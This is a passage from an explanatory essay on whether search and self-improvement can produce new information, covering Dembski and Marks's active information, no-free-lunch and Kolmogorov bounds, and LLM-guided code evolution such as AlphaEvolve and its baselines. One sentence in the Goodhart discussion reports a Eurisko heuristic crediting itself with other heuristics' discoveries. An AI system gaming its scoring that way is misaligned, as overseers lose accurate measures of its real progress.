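William Dembski and Robert Marks tried to measure how much a successful search owes to prior knowledge. Both are known for defending intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), Dembski and Marks compare the chance *p* that a blind search succeeds with the chance *q* that an assisted one does:

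active information = log₂(*q* ÷ *p*)

Suppose a lock has ten two-position switches, and only one of the 1,024 settings opens it. A blind guess succeeds with probability *p* = 1/1024. If someone tells you the correct positions of nine switches, two settings remain and *q* = 1/2. The active information is log₂(512), or 9 bits, one for each switch revealed. False information can make the figure negative by leaving you with a lower chance of success than a blind guess.

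Dembski and Marks conclude that a search algorithm can't create this information, which "results from the action of the programmer". But their own discussion includes another source, since they note that a safe-cracker can listen to the tumblers. Suppose the ten-switch lock clicks whenever a switch moves into its correct position. Anyone who flips the switches one at a time, and flips back those that don't click, will certainly open it. That is 10 bits of active information. Whoever devised the procedure had to know that clicks matter, but the information about the combination came from the lock.

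Bird and Layzell's evolved radio is a real example, because the signal it relied on came from nearby computers and not from the experimenters.

Extra guesses also count as active information. Dembski and Marks calculate that *Q* guesses add about log₂ *Q* bits compared with one. Someone who knows nothing about the combination but tries 512 different settings at random will open the ten-switch lock half the time, and so gets the same 9 bits as the person with the tip. Giving the blind search the same number of guesses, as Dembski and Marks do in one of their examples, removes this effect. But the measure then leaves out the advantage of a faster computer, which matters a great deal for forecasts about machines.

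In *The Search for a Search* (2010), Dembski and Marks ask where the good search came from. Under a theorem they later published with Winston Ewert, at most a fraction *p* ÷ *q* of all possible searches can succeed with probability *q* or more. For the lock, that is one search in 512, so choosing a good search blindly is about as hard as gaining the 9 bits directly. Dembski still holds this view. In ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), he discusses his principle that a search only redistributes information from existing sources.

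Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, reply that "all possible searches" includes absurd ones that ignore the scores or deliberately look for bad candidates. Any process that favours higher scores belongs to a tiny minority of them, even if nobody chose it. In a follow-up post, *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), they explain that they dispute only the conclusions people draw from the mathematics.

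Their example is an organism with 1,000 DNA bases. In each generation, it moves to the fittest of the 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one base. One such move is about 3,001 times as likely as a single random draw to reach the fittest sequence of all. English also simulated the worst kind of landscape, where every sequence has a random fitness. The organism typically stopped at a peak fitter than 99.98% of all sequences.

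That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the organism examines 3,000 neighbours before each move, and Wolpert and Macready would count each one as an evaluation. The best of 5,000 sequences drawn at random would also beat about 99.98% of the rest. On a random landscape, selection does no better per evaluation than random sampling, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires.

Felsenstein and English argue more convincingly that real landscapes are not random. On a random landscape, changing one base is as disruptive as changing all of them. In real organisms it usually isn't, because most physical interactions are weak at long range, so the effects of one change are partly independent of the effects of others. Dembski and Marks can call this smoothness built-in information, but the laws of physics could supply it by themselves, as Felsenstein had written in *A peer-reviewed article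 that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)* (2009). Whether someone designed those laws doesn't matter for predictions about machines, because a program that tests its candidates in the physical world benefits from the smoothness either way.

### The argument against self-evolving superintelligence

Articles such as Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) brought these ideas into the Singularity debate. Researchers had used a program to evolve machine-learning algorithms from 100 random combinations of mathematical operations, and it had rediscovered simple neural networks. The programmer Jonathan Bartlett responded that there is no universally good search, and that expecting the method to extend to larger and broader problems showed a deep misunderstanding. But the no-free-lunch theorem covers performance on all problems, and a method can extend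 to many more problems that are still far fewer than all of them.

The engineer Eric Holloway made a different argument in the same article. He said that he and Marks had proved that no algorithm can generate endless novelty. Their 2018 proof shows instead that no algorithm can *detect* unlimited novelty.

The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system has a limit above which it can't prove the complexity of any particular string, although nearly all strings have a complexity above that limit. An observer who relies on such proofs can therefore never confirm that a run is producing ever more complex things.

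The run may still be producing highly complex objects. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually pass any chosen level of complexity, because only finitely many numbers have programs shorter than a given length. Counting is not inventive, though, so rising complexity is a poor test of the kind of novelty that matters. Measurements are needed to determine whether real evolutionary runs reach a plateau.

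Holloway also relied on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being informative once it becomes a target. One of Eurisko's heuristics got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries, so the danger is real. But Goodhart's law is a tendency, not a theorem, and it doesn't establish his conclusion that "the only known source of such fundamental insights is humans". AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

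The claim that these theorems limit machines but not people assumes that a computer could not carry out human thought. In a parable by Holloway (2018), a king asks whether invention will cease if a machine can't invent without limit. His adviser replies that the limit applies only to machines, and that we don't know that people are machines. If a computer could carry out human thought, the same theorems apply to us, and they have not stopped us from inventing things.

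### Why the complexity bound allows superhuman programs

Kolmogorov complexity does limit what a program can produce:

complexity of output ≤ complexity of program + complexity of inputs + number of random bits used + a constant

This is because the program, its inputs and its random bits, plus a short instruction to run it, together form one description of the output. The shortest description can't be longer than that.

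The bound limits the length of a description, not how useful the output is or how hard it was to find. Only in that narrow sense does it support the claim that you can't get out more than you put in. It allows a perfect chess player, for example, because a program that played perfectly by examining every possible continuation would fit on a few pages. That program would take too long to run in practice, but the bound ignores running time.

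*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without records of human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, yet after thousands of hours on specialized chips they produced a superhuman player with megabytes of learned numbers. Its random choices don't explain the difference, because a computer can generate such choices from a short seed. In one sense AlphaZero's designers put in everything it learned, as a set of axioms contains every theorem that follows from it. But they did not know what followed from the rules of chess, and working it out took a great deal of computing.

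Long computation doesn't always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rows of 64 cells, each of which changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps each and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The three programs were almost the same length and used the same amount of computation. With one rule, the models learned to predict the result almost at once. With another, they made no progress because the result looked random. With the third, they kept improving as they trained because the rule had produced complicated patterns that were partly predictable.

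Information theory also sets a limit that does matter in practice, which is that processing data can't create new information about the outside world. A program sealed off from the world can work out chess strategy, because that follows from the rules. But someone or something has to run an experiment to find out which of two drugs cures a disease, unless the answer follows from information the program already has.

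*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues against self-improvement, starting from this limit. It considers a model that trains its successor on its own output. If the successor is trained only to reproduce that output, perfect training gives the same model. Imperfect training gives a different model, but nothing in the process makes it better.

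Zenil and colleagues call this thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". It applies when the same model proposes the changes and judges them. Experiments, measurements and proof checkers can reject a bad change independently of the model, and none requires a person to be present.

The error can still approach zero when the share of outside correction shrinks towards zero. In their simplest model, each round of training gives some weight to outside data and removes that fraction of the remaining error. With weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error left after *t* rounds is 1/(*t* + 1) of the original, which approaches zero. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of the error remains forever. The difference is that the sum of the weights grows without limit in the first case but not in the second. In the subtitle, Zenil and colleagues say that the Singularity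 is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them. They say that frontier developers already include this in their systems.

### Szabo's argument for specialists

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, argued in 2011 that general intelligence would need too much computation to compete. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Hutter also defined a version with limits on time and program length, but its computation time doubles with every extra bit of program length allowed. At 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it must consider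 about 10^30 programs.

An algorithm that exploits something known about its problem can be exponentially faster than one that does not. Szabo connected this with the division of labour in economics. He expected intelligence to arrive as a vast number of narrow programs, each far better at its own task than any general system. He thought that even if someone built a general intelligence, these programs would outcompete it in the marketplace.

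One reader replied that a system like AIXI would become more specialized as its observations ruled out possible worlds, and that it would only need to earn more than it cost to run. Szabo answered that it would learn so slowly that specialists would succeed before it did. He was probably right about AIXI. But AIXI needs so much computation because it is designed to handle every world that a computer could simulate, and a less general system doesn't need that much.

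The same reader pointed out that people are inefficient general-purpose thinkers who still manage to use specialized tools. Szabo replied that the human mind is itself a collection of special-purpose techniques. That may be true, but it weakens his case. If such a collection can learn law, run a business and design computers, then a machine could be another such collection, and Good's argument requires nothing more general than that.

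Szabo also doubted that genetic programming could usefully evolve its own search procedure, because the only way to find out how well a procedure works is to run it. Each evaluation therefore takes a lot of computation, but people who design search procedures have to test them too.

So far, the market has not developed as Szabo expected. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that write software and prove theorems, although they often use specialized tools. In one respect, his forecast was close to the one he was criticizing, because he thought specialized software would eventually do more than 99.999% of the intellectual work. That would satisfy the breadth claim if we count the machines together. He argues mainly against the idea of a single general system that leaves everyone else behind.

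A more recent version of the specialization argument makes the same concession more openly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that people are not truly general and that AI research should not aim for generality. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the paper uses the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of artificial general intelligence that require true generality. But the goal it proposes instead is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, which is very close to what the breadth claim predicts.

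Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Hassabis accepts the practical constraint from the no-free-lunch theorem but still considers brains extremely general. The theorems rule out a universal problem-solver, one that beats every rival on every possible problem. The feasibility and breadth claims only compare machines with people, who are not universal problem-solvers either. A machine that improves its own methods needs them to work better on the problems it actually meets, even if they do worse on random tables of scores. Wolpert and Macready explicitly left running time out of their analysis, and Kolmogorov complexity does not account for it, so neither result can test the speed claim by showing how quickly improvements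 will follow one another.

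## Evolutionary search guided by language models

The theorems do not specify where a search gets the knowledge that fits it to its problem. Koza supplied most of it when he chose the building blocks and the evaluator. In code evolution, much of it comes from the language model that writes the new variants.

Since 2023, evolutionary search systems guided by language models have broken published records in mathematics. For these records to show that evolution now works on software, where Yampolskiy had found only failures, the evolutionary part of the systems must contribute substantially to the results. Several research groups tested in 2026 whether it does.

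### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2023) announced that its program FunSearch was the first to use a language model to make discoveries on open problems in the mathematical sciences. One problem concerned cap sets. In a grid whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, a cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. On a 3-by-3 grid, the largest cap sets have four points, for example (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512.

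Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues acknowledge at the start of *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that language models sometimes make things up. Their system, FunSearch, therefore tested what the model wrote. The model wrote only a short function that gave each point a priority. A fixed program, written by the researchers, went through the points in order of priority and added each one to a set if it did not complete a line. The function's score was the size of the resulting set, so a bad suggestion scored badly but did no other harm.

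AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 and can rewrite whole programs instead of one function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop, which runs like this:

1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be naive.
2. The system draws some earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
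3. A language model writes a change to the code.
4. The system runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. Programs that work and score well go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

This is the same loop as for the eight-bit strings, with the language model in place of crossover and mutation.

A database that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill up with near copies of one program. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve can divide its population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. It can also use MAP-Elites, a method that groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so short programs compete only with each other.

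An evolving program can contain the answer or search for it. One problem given to AlphaEvolve is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate program can list the centres and radii, or it can start from a random arrangement and improve it. In both cases, the evaluator checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii.

### Why a model's edits work better than random mutations

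Language models largely avoid the problem that kept random mutation from evolving software, because they mostly propose changes that a programmer might make, and many of these leave the program working.

A team at IBM published the edits its language model made, along with their effects. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, evolved programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes, which spread information over many physical qubits so that a quantum computer can repair errors. A good code stores many logical qubits and has a large *distance*, the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the stored information without detection. About 70% of the model's new programs passed a first test, which was to produce a code that stores at least one logical qubit in each of two small cases.

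The best program of the first campaign was only five edits from the starting program. One of these edits widened the range of exponents that the program tried and added a rule from number theory, which raised the score by 22%. Another edit raised it by 40%. The best code so far kept its two variables in separate polynomials, so the model wrote a new strategy that built only codes of that type. Cruz-Benito and colleagues point out that ordinary mutation operators, which change a number or copy a block of code, could not have produced this edit.

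The same step also misled the search. Every code with separated variables had a distance of 4 or less, which makes their error correction weak, but the evaluator gave distance estimates up to 12 times too high, so the search kept favouring these codes. A model can propose larger and more sensible changes than random mutation, but the evaluator still determines which changes count as progress.

### AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics

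Google DeepMind (2025) tested its AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It reported that the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. The improvements are better evidence of discovery than the matches, because some of the known solutions may have been in the model's training data.

In a larger test, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). It rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved several. In some, it also turned results for a few input values into a formula that holds for all input values. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists two of the successes: new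 bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction, and an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Google DeepMind said that its team could set up most of the original experiments in hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints they had failed to state and which rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible, since experts can start a run within hours and still need months to learn how to specify the problem.

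Tao sees much of AlphaEvolve's value in how quickly it lets mathematicians try things out. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's first year, he says that mathematicians "can now quickly test potential inequalities for counterexamples", which improves their intuition and helps them find rigorous proofs. According to the update, AlphaEvolve also helped solve some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers.

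### Forty-eight multiplications instead of forty-nine

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) explains that a fast method for small matrices also yields a fast method for large ones. You cut each large matrix into four blocks and treat the blocks like numbers. Strassen's method then needs seven multiplications of half-sized matrices, and you apply it again to each of those multiplications. Doubling the size *n* increases the number of multiplications sevenfold instead of eightfold, so it grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7. *Notes on Fast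 Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) gives this exponent as just under 2.808.

Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a procedure that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve produced the procedure indirectly, by evolving a search algorithm that then found it. Google DeepMind says this evolution took 15 mutations.

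If a 4-by-4 method uses *m* multiplications, its exponent is

log *m* ÷ log 4

For matrices of 4,096 rows, which one can cut into quarters six times, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Multiplications for 4-by-4 | Exponent | Multiplications for 4,096-by-4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 3 | 68.7 billion |
| Strassen | 49 | 2.807 | 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.792 | 12.2 billion |

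The new procedure saves about 12% of the multiplications at this size. According to a footnote in the AlphaEvolve paper, quoted in the programmers' forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*, people already knew of methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods don't work recursively on larger matrices.

AlphaEvolve's exponent for matrix multiplication was never a record. Over several decades, researchers using quite different techniques had brought the exponent down to just above 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October 2026, OpenAI released a faster method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Later that month, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published his own account of it, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). In November, OpenAI published a 111-page proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, along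 with a machine-checked version of part of the proof. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that this contradicts the old conjecture that the exponent is 2.

A 4-by-4 method would need about 22.6 multiplications to match an exponent of 2.25. The method with 48 was a real discovery that people had failed to make since 1969, but it closed very little of the gap between Strassen's exponent and 2.25.

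### Plain sampling against a full pipeline

The Scientific American article *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* quotes Mario Krenn, who leads a research group on artificial scientists, as calling AlphaEvolve "the first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose LLMs" (large language models). In that description, he credits the language model and doesn't mention the evolutionary search.

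One can test this by running the same model without evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave every method $20 of calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 models. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source pipeline from Sakana AI.

They compared it with two much simpler methods. Plain sampling has the model write many programs, each from scratch, and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling has the model write programs in batches over a few rounds, and before each new batch it shows the model a random selection of the earlier programs that ran successfully. This method uses scores only at the end, to pick the best program.

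Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of the 9 problems, and sequential sampling did so on 6. Five of the problems show the range of outcomes:

| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
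| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

All three cheap methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve on the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The gap could be due to AlphaEvolve's probably much larger budget and greater help from experts, or it could mean that a good evolutionary search matters on problems that require building on partial solutions. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because the full comparison cost more than 70 dollars each time, so luck may have decided some of the closer results.

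Expert hints in the prompt improved ShinkaEvolve's results on the circle problem. The standard prompt includes advice to mix circles of different sizes and to think carefully about the corners and edges. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs, compared with one of three runs when the prompt only described the problem. A pipeline can therefore look more efficient than others merely because its developers wrote a more helpful prompt.

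The formulation of the problem mattered even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns functions and their Fourier transforms, and the best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve and all three cheap methods lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem by hand to cover a larger class of functions and make optimization easier. For another 20 dollars, each of the three methods they ran reached 0.3482. On these rounded figures, the reformulation improved the bound by about twenty times as much as search had on the old version. Search was still needed to find the new bound, but the choice among the three methods made little difference.

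Their other tests gave similar results. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 difficult optimization tasks, and it beat AIDE, a pipeline designed for machine-learning competitions, on 6 of 10. The budgets in all these tests were small by a large company's standards, but Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for much larger ones. They cite a May 2026 study by George Tsoukalas and others, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

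### What selection adds

Sequential sampling might have done better still if it had used the scores, so these results don't show that selection is useless. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tried the simplest way of using scores. Their method keeps only the best program so far. In each round, a language model writes up to 512 separate edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well.

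On the circle problem, Hill Sampling reached 2.635983, the best result of any published method, after 14 rounds and less than five hours on eight graphics processors. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, it beat AlphaEvolve's score in 12 hours. It used small models that anyone can download, with 20 and 24 billion parameters. It beat AlphaEvolve by less than 0.01% on both problems, which suggests that they leave little room for any method to do much better than the others.

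Hill Sampling reached only 96% of AlphaEvolve's score on sums and differences of sets, and repeated sampling did no better. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the starting program, which searched for sets of integers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can extend into the millions. When they removed the starting program, switched to another model and mentioned the sparse sets in the prompt, they reached 99%. As with the uncertainty inequality, guiding the search toward the right kind of solution helped more than changing the search method.

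On the overlap problem, they also restored standard evolutionary techniques one at a time: keeping several top programs, adding random or deliberately dissimilar ones, combining programs in one prompt, and evolving separate subpopulations. None of these gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. Evolving the model itself, by adjusting its billions of parameters towards versions that scored better, did not help either. On the circle problem, this raised the average quality of the programs but lowered the quality of the best one.

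Beck and colleagues accurately call Hill Sampling "a simple evolutionary algorithm". It clearly outperformed repeated sampling on the circle problem. Their results therefore support selection itself, though they count against elaborate pipelines.

In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) measured the benefit of evolution more directly. Least squares is the standard way of fitting a formula to data, and they wanted programs that do it faster on particular kinds of data. On one task, the best of many independent samples from the model ran 1.48 times as fast as the starting program, while the best program evolved by ShinkaEvolve ran 1.71 times as fast. The model therefore achieved most of the improvement without evolution.

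This is a single task, and Lange is one of ShinkaEvolve's developers, but the study also reports the method's limits. According to the study, the discovered programs often recombine techniques that experts already know, and genuinely new high-level ideas remain hard to find. Recombination can still be very useful when a run costs about 10 dollars and takes about three hours. On particle physics data, one discovered program was twice as fast as the best existing alternative.

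*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system beat two other open-source pipelines on 6 of 9 problems under matched conditions. This comparison does not show how much better any of the pipelines is than plain sampling.

### Removing the model instead

Cruz-Benito and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping the evolution and removing the language model. An ordinary genetic algorithm made random changes to the same kind of program that the model had edited. The score was the total number of logical qubits in the best codes across eight test cases. The genetic algorithm averaged 1,037, while the best program the language model had evolved scored 704. The genetic algorithm also needed fewer evaluations, 14,000 compared with 213,000.

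On its face, this is a striking defeat for the language model. But the score ignored distance, and every code that this genetic algorithm found had a distance of 2 or less. Such a code may detect an error but can't correct one. A standard measure of quality takes both properties into account:

figure of merit = logical qubits × distance² ÷ physical qubits

A well-known code with 12 logical qubits, 144 physical qubits and a distance of 12 has a figure of merit of 12. The genetic algorithm's largest codes had half as many logical qubits as physical ones, so with a distance of 2 their figure of merit was at most ½ × 4 = 2. A second genetic algorithm, which varied the exponents directly, found some real error-correcting codes, but none with a figure of merit above 4. The language model's best code reached 12, but it turned out to be two copies of the well-known code side by side. Its next best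 reached 8.

The language model found much better codes, but the comparison was not fair. The first genetic algorithm received no information about distance, so it could not select for it. The language model's search received distance estimates, though badly inflated ones, and evaluated about 15 times as many candidates. Nobody has yet published results for the genetic algorithm with the same evaluator and budget.

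The IBM experiments also give some evidence that the search matters. With a population of 100 programs, three leading models used together found nothing that a single cheaper model had not already found. With a population of 1,000 and twice as many rounds, the same three models found 145 new descriptions of codes, though many described the same code in different ways.

### The proofs of 2026

If a capable model does most of the work, then capable models should also make discoveries without an evolutionary search around them. The mathematical results of 2026 are the natural place to look:

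| Result | Who or what gets the credit | Is evolutionary search part of the credit? |
|---|---|---|
| New Ramsey bounds and help with Erdős problems | AlphaEvolve, with mathematicians | Yes |
| Many other Erdős problems | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Pro models | No |
| Crouzeix's conjecture, on functions of matrices | Two mathematicians, with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | No |
| Ten results on longstanding problems | OpenAI's internal Astra model | No |
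| A matrix multiplication method with exponent 9/4 | An unnamed internal OpenAI model | No |

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* lists the ten Astra results, which include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that non-sofic groups exist. Both address famous questions in abstract algebra and analysis. Crouzeix's conjecture is a more mixed case. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger credited the model with exploring strategies and with the idea that led to the proof, but they developed and wrote the final proof themselves.

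Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI attributed its October result to an unnamed internal model. The model could still have run inside an evolutionary loop, because the attribution doesn't establish how many attempts it made or whether anything selected among them. Many attempts, with a check on each, would already be close to plain sampling. So the OpenAI results are good evidence that models can do such mathematics, but only moderate evidence that they can do it without evolution.

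AlphaEvolve typically produces an object, such as an arrangement of spheres, that anyone can check and that is better than the previous best. Finding better methods for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices, however many times, cannot establish that the exponent of matrix multiplication is never below 9/4, because that is a statement about every possible method. A search can look for a proof of such a statement if it has a way to score the attempts, as Tsoukalas and colleagues did with formal proofs.

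### Evidence about models or about evolution

The tests suggest that most of the ability comes from the base model. Researchers who removed most of the evolutionary components but kept the model found that performance fell only slightly and sometimes improved. Without a model, evolution needed thousands of generations to write an ordinary program that prints "hi". No single experiment has made both comparisons on the same task, and the kissing number result is a reason for caution, but evidence that reversed the overall conclusion would be very surprising.

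Someone who already knows how well language models write code and prove theorems should therefore treat AlphaEvolve's successes as only modest further evidence for the feasibility claim, because those successes partly reflect the same abilities. Counting the models and the evolutionary systems built on them as two independent lines of progress would repeat the mistake of treating Koza's 76 results as 76 separate confirmations.

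AlphaEvolve applies to a broader range of problems than Koza's methods. Koza's group had to devise one way of building candidates for circuits and another for lenses, while AlphaEvolve works on any problem that people can express as a program with a score. The same system handled 67 problems from four branches of mathematics. This flexibility comes from the language model, which has some knowledge of all these fields, and from the generality of computer code.

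Eurisko stopped improving until Lenat supplied something new. A code-evolution run also reaches a ceiling, but its operators can replace the language model with a better one and start again without redesigning anything. Beck and colleagues improved their result on the overlap problem just by switching from one small model to another. Forecasts for code evolution therefore depend mainly on forecasts for language models, and a plateau in one year's runs is weak evidence about how the next year's will do.

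Sceptics can fairly point to the reformulation of the uncertainty inequality. People chose the space in which AlphaEvolve and its rivals searched, and choosing a better one improved the result more than all the searching in the old one. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that current systems keep fixed the things that matter most. This is a limitation of the pipelines, but not necessarily of the models. The method behind the 9/4 exponent did not come from refining 4-by-4 schemes, and a model that can find a new approach to a problem that hard may also be able to restate a problem for a search to work on.

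None of these mathematical results tests the speed claim, because a faster way to multiply matrices or a denser packing of circles does not usually make the next discovery come sooner. There are special cases, such as when AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on.

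## Which problems can be scored automatically

What systems like AlphaEvolve can achieve depends on how many problems have a usable score and whether these include the ones that matter for the Singularity.

Selection depends only on the evaluator's score. When the score was the number of ones in an eight-bit string, 11110000 and 00001111 both scored 4, so selection didn't favour either. A property that doesn't affect the score survives by luck or because it happens to accompany one that does.

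Problems differ greatly in how easily anyone can build an evaluator for them:

| How to score a candidate | Examples | Typical time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check by computer | Proofs, sphere packings, the speed of a program | Milliseconds to hours | Stating the problem precisely |
| Physical test | Making a material, binding a protein | Hours to months | Slow tests and ambiguous measurements |
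| Judgment of worth | Which research question to pursue | Sometimes years | Experts disagree |

Some exact checks cover more cases than others. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an accepted proof holds for every case the theorem covers. A program's speed is easy to measure, but the evaluator must also confirm that the faster program still gives correct answers, and it can usually test only some of the possible inputs.

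Most published measurements of AI progress come from problems whose answers can be checked exactly. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. Benchmarks can therefore overstate what AI systems do in practice. They can also understate it, because they usually allow only small budgets and short runs.

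### Szabo's argument from simulation

In his 2011 case against the Singularity, Nick Szabo argued that evolutionary algorithms depend on simulations to evaluate their designs. An algorithm that designs circuits needs a circuit simulator, and one that designs machines needs a simulation of mechanics. Such methods, he argued, can learn about the real world only as well as the simulation represents it. He thought that outside a few simple areas, simulations leave out so much that the results are usually useless. He therefore expected large gains where simulation is good, much smaller gains elsewhere, and slow improvement as simulations get better, but no runaway growth.

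Szabo's main evidence was Koza's record with genetic programming. Szabo estimated that about 20 years of genetic programming had produced about 20 useful inventions, mostly involving aspects of circuits that are easy to simulate. Koza's count of 76 results included rediscoveries, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The successes do mostly involve things that are easy to simulate, as Koza expected.

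The conclusion about a runaway doesn't follow as easily for software, because running a program shows how it behaves without any simulation of the outside world. A self-improving system might therefore improve its software a great deal even if it simulates chemistry badly. Szabo's objection that search procedures are expensive to test still applies, but the cost of computing can fall much faster than our understanding of chemistry improves.

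His argument also assumes that a search must learn from a simulation, but Thompson had already run a search in 1996 that scored circuits on a real chip. Doing the same in chemistry or biology requires a machine that can carry out experiments.

### How a robot scientist closes the loop

The best-known early example is Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues built in Wales and described in 2009. Biologists had not identified the genes for some enzymes in baker's yeast. Adam proposed a gene for one of these enzymes, predicted how yeast without that gene would grow on particular nutrients, and chose an experiment to test the prediction. Its robotic equipment then grew the yeast and measured the growth, and Adam used the results to revise its hypotheses. King's next robot, Eve, screened chemicals for potential drugs. It tested some of the chemicals in a library, learned which structures tended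 to work, and used this to choose what to test next, rather than testing every chemical.

The A-Lab at Berkeley applies the same idea to inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe this procedure:

1. Researchers supply a target compound that calculations predict to be stable.
2. Models trained on published recipes propose up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature.
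3. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them, and grind the product.
4. An X-ray machine records how the powder scatters X-rays, and other models estimate which compounds it contains.
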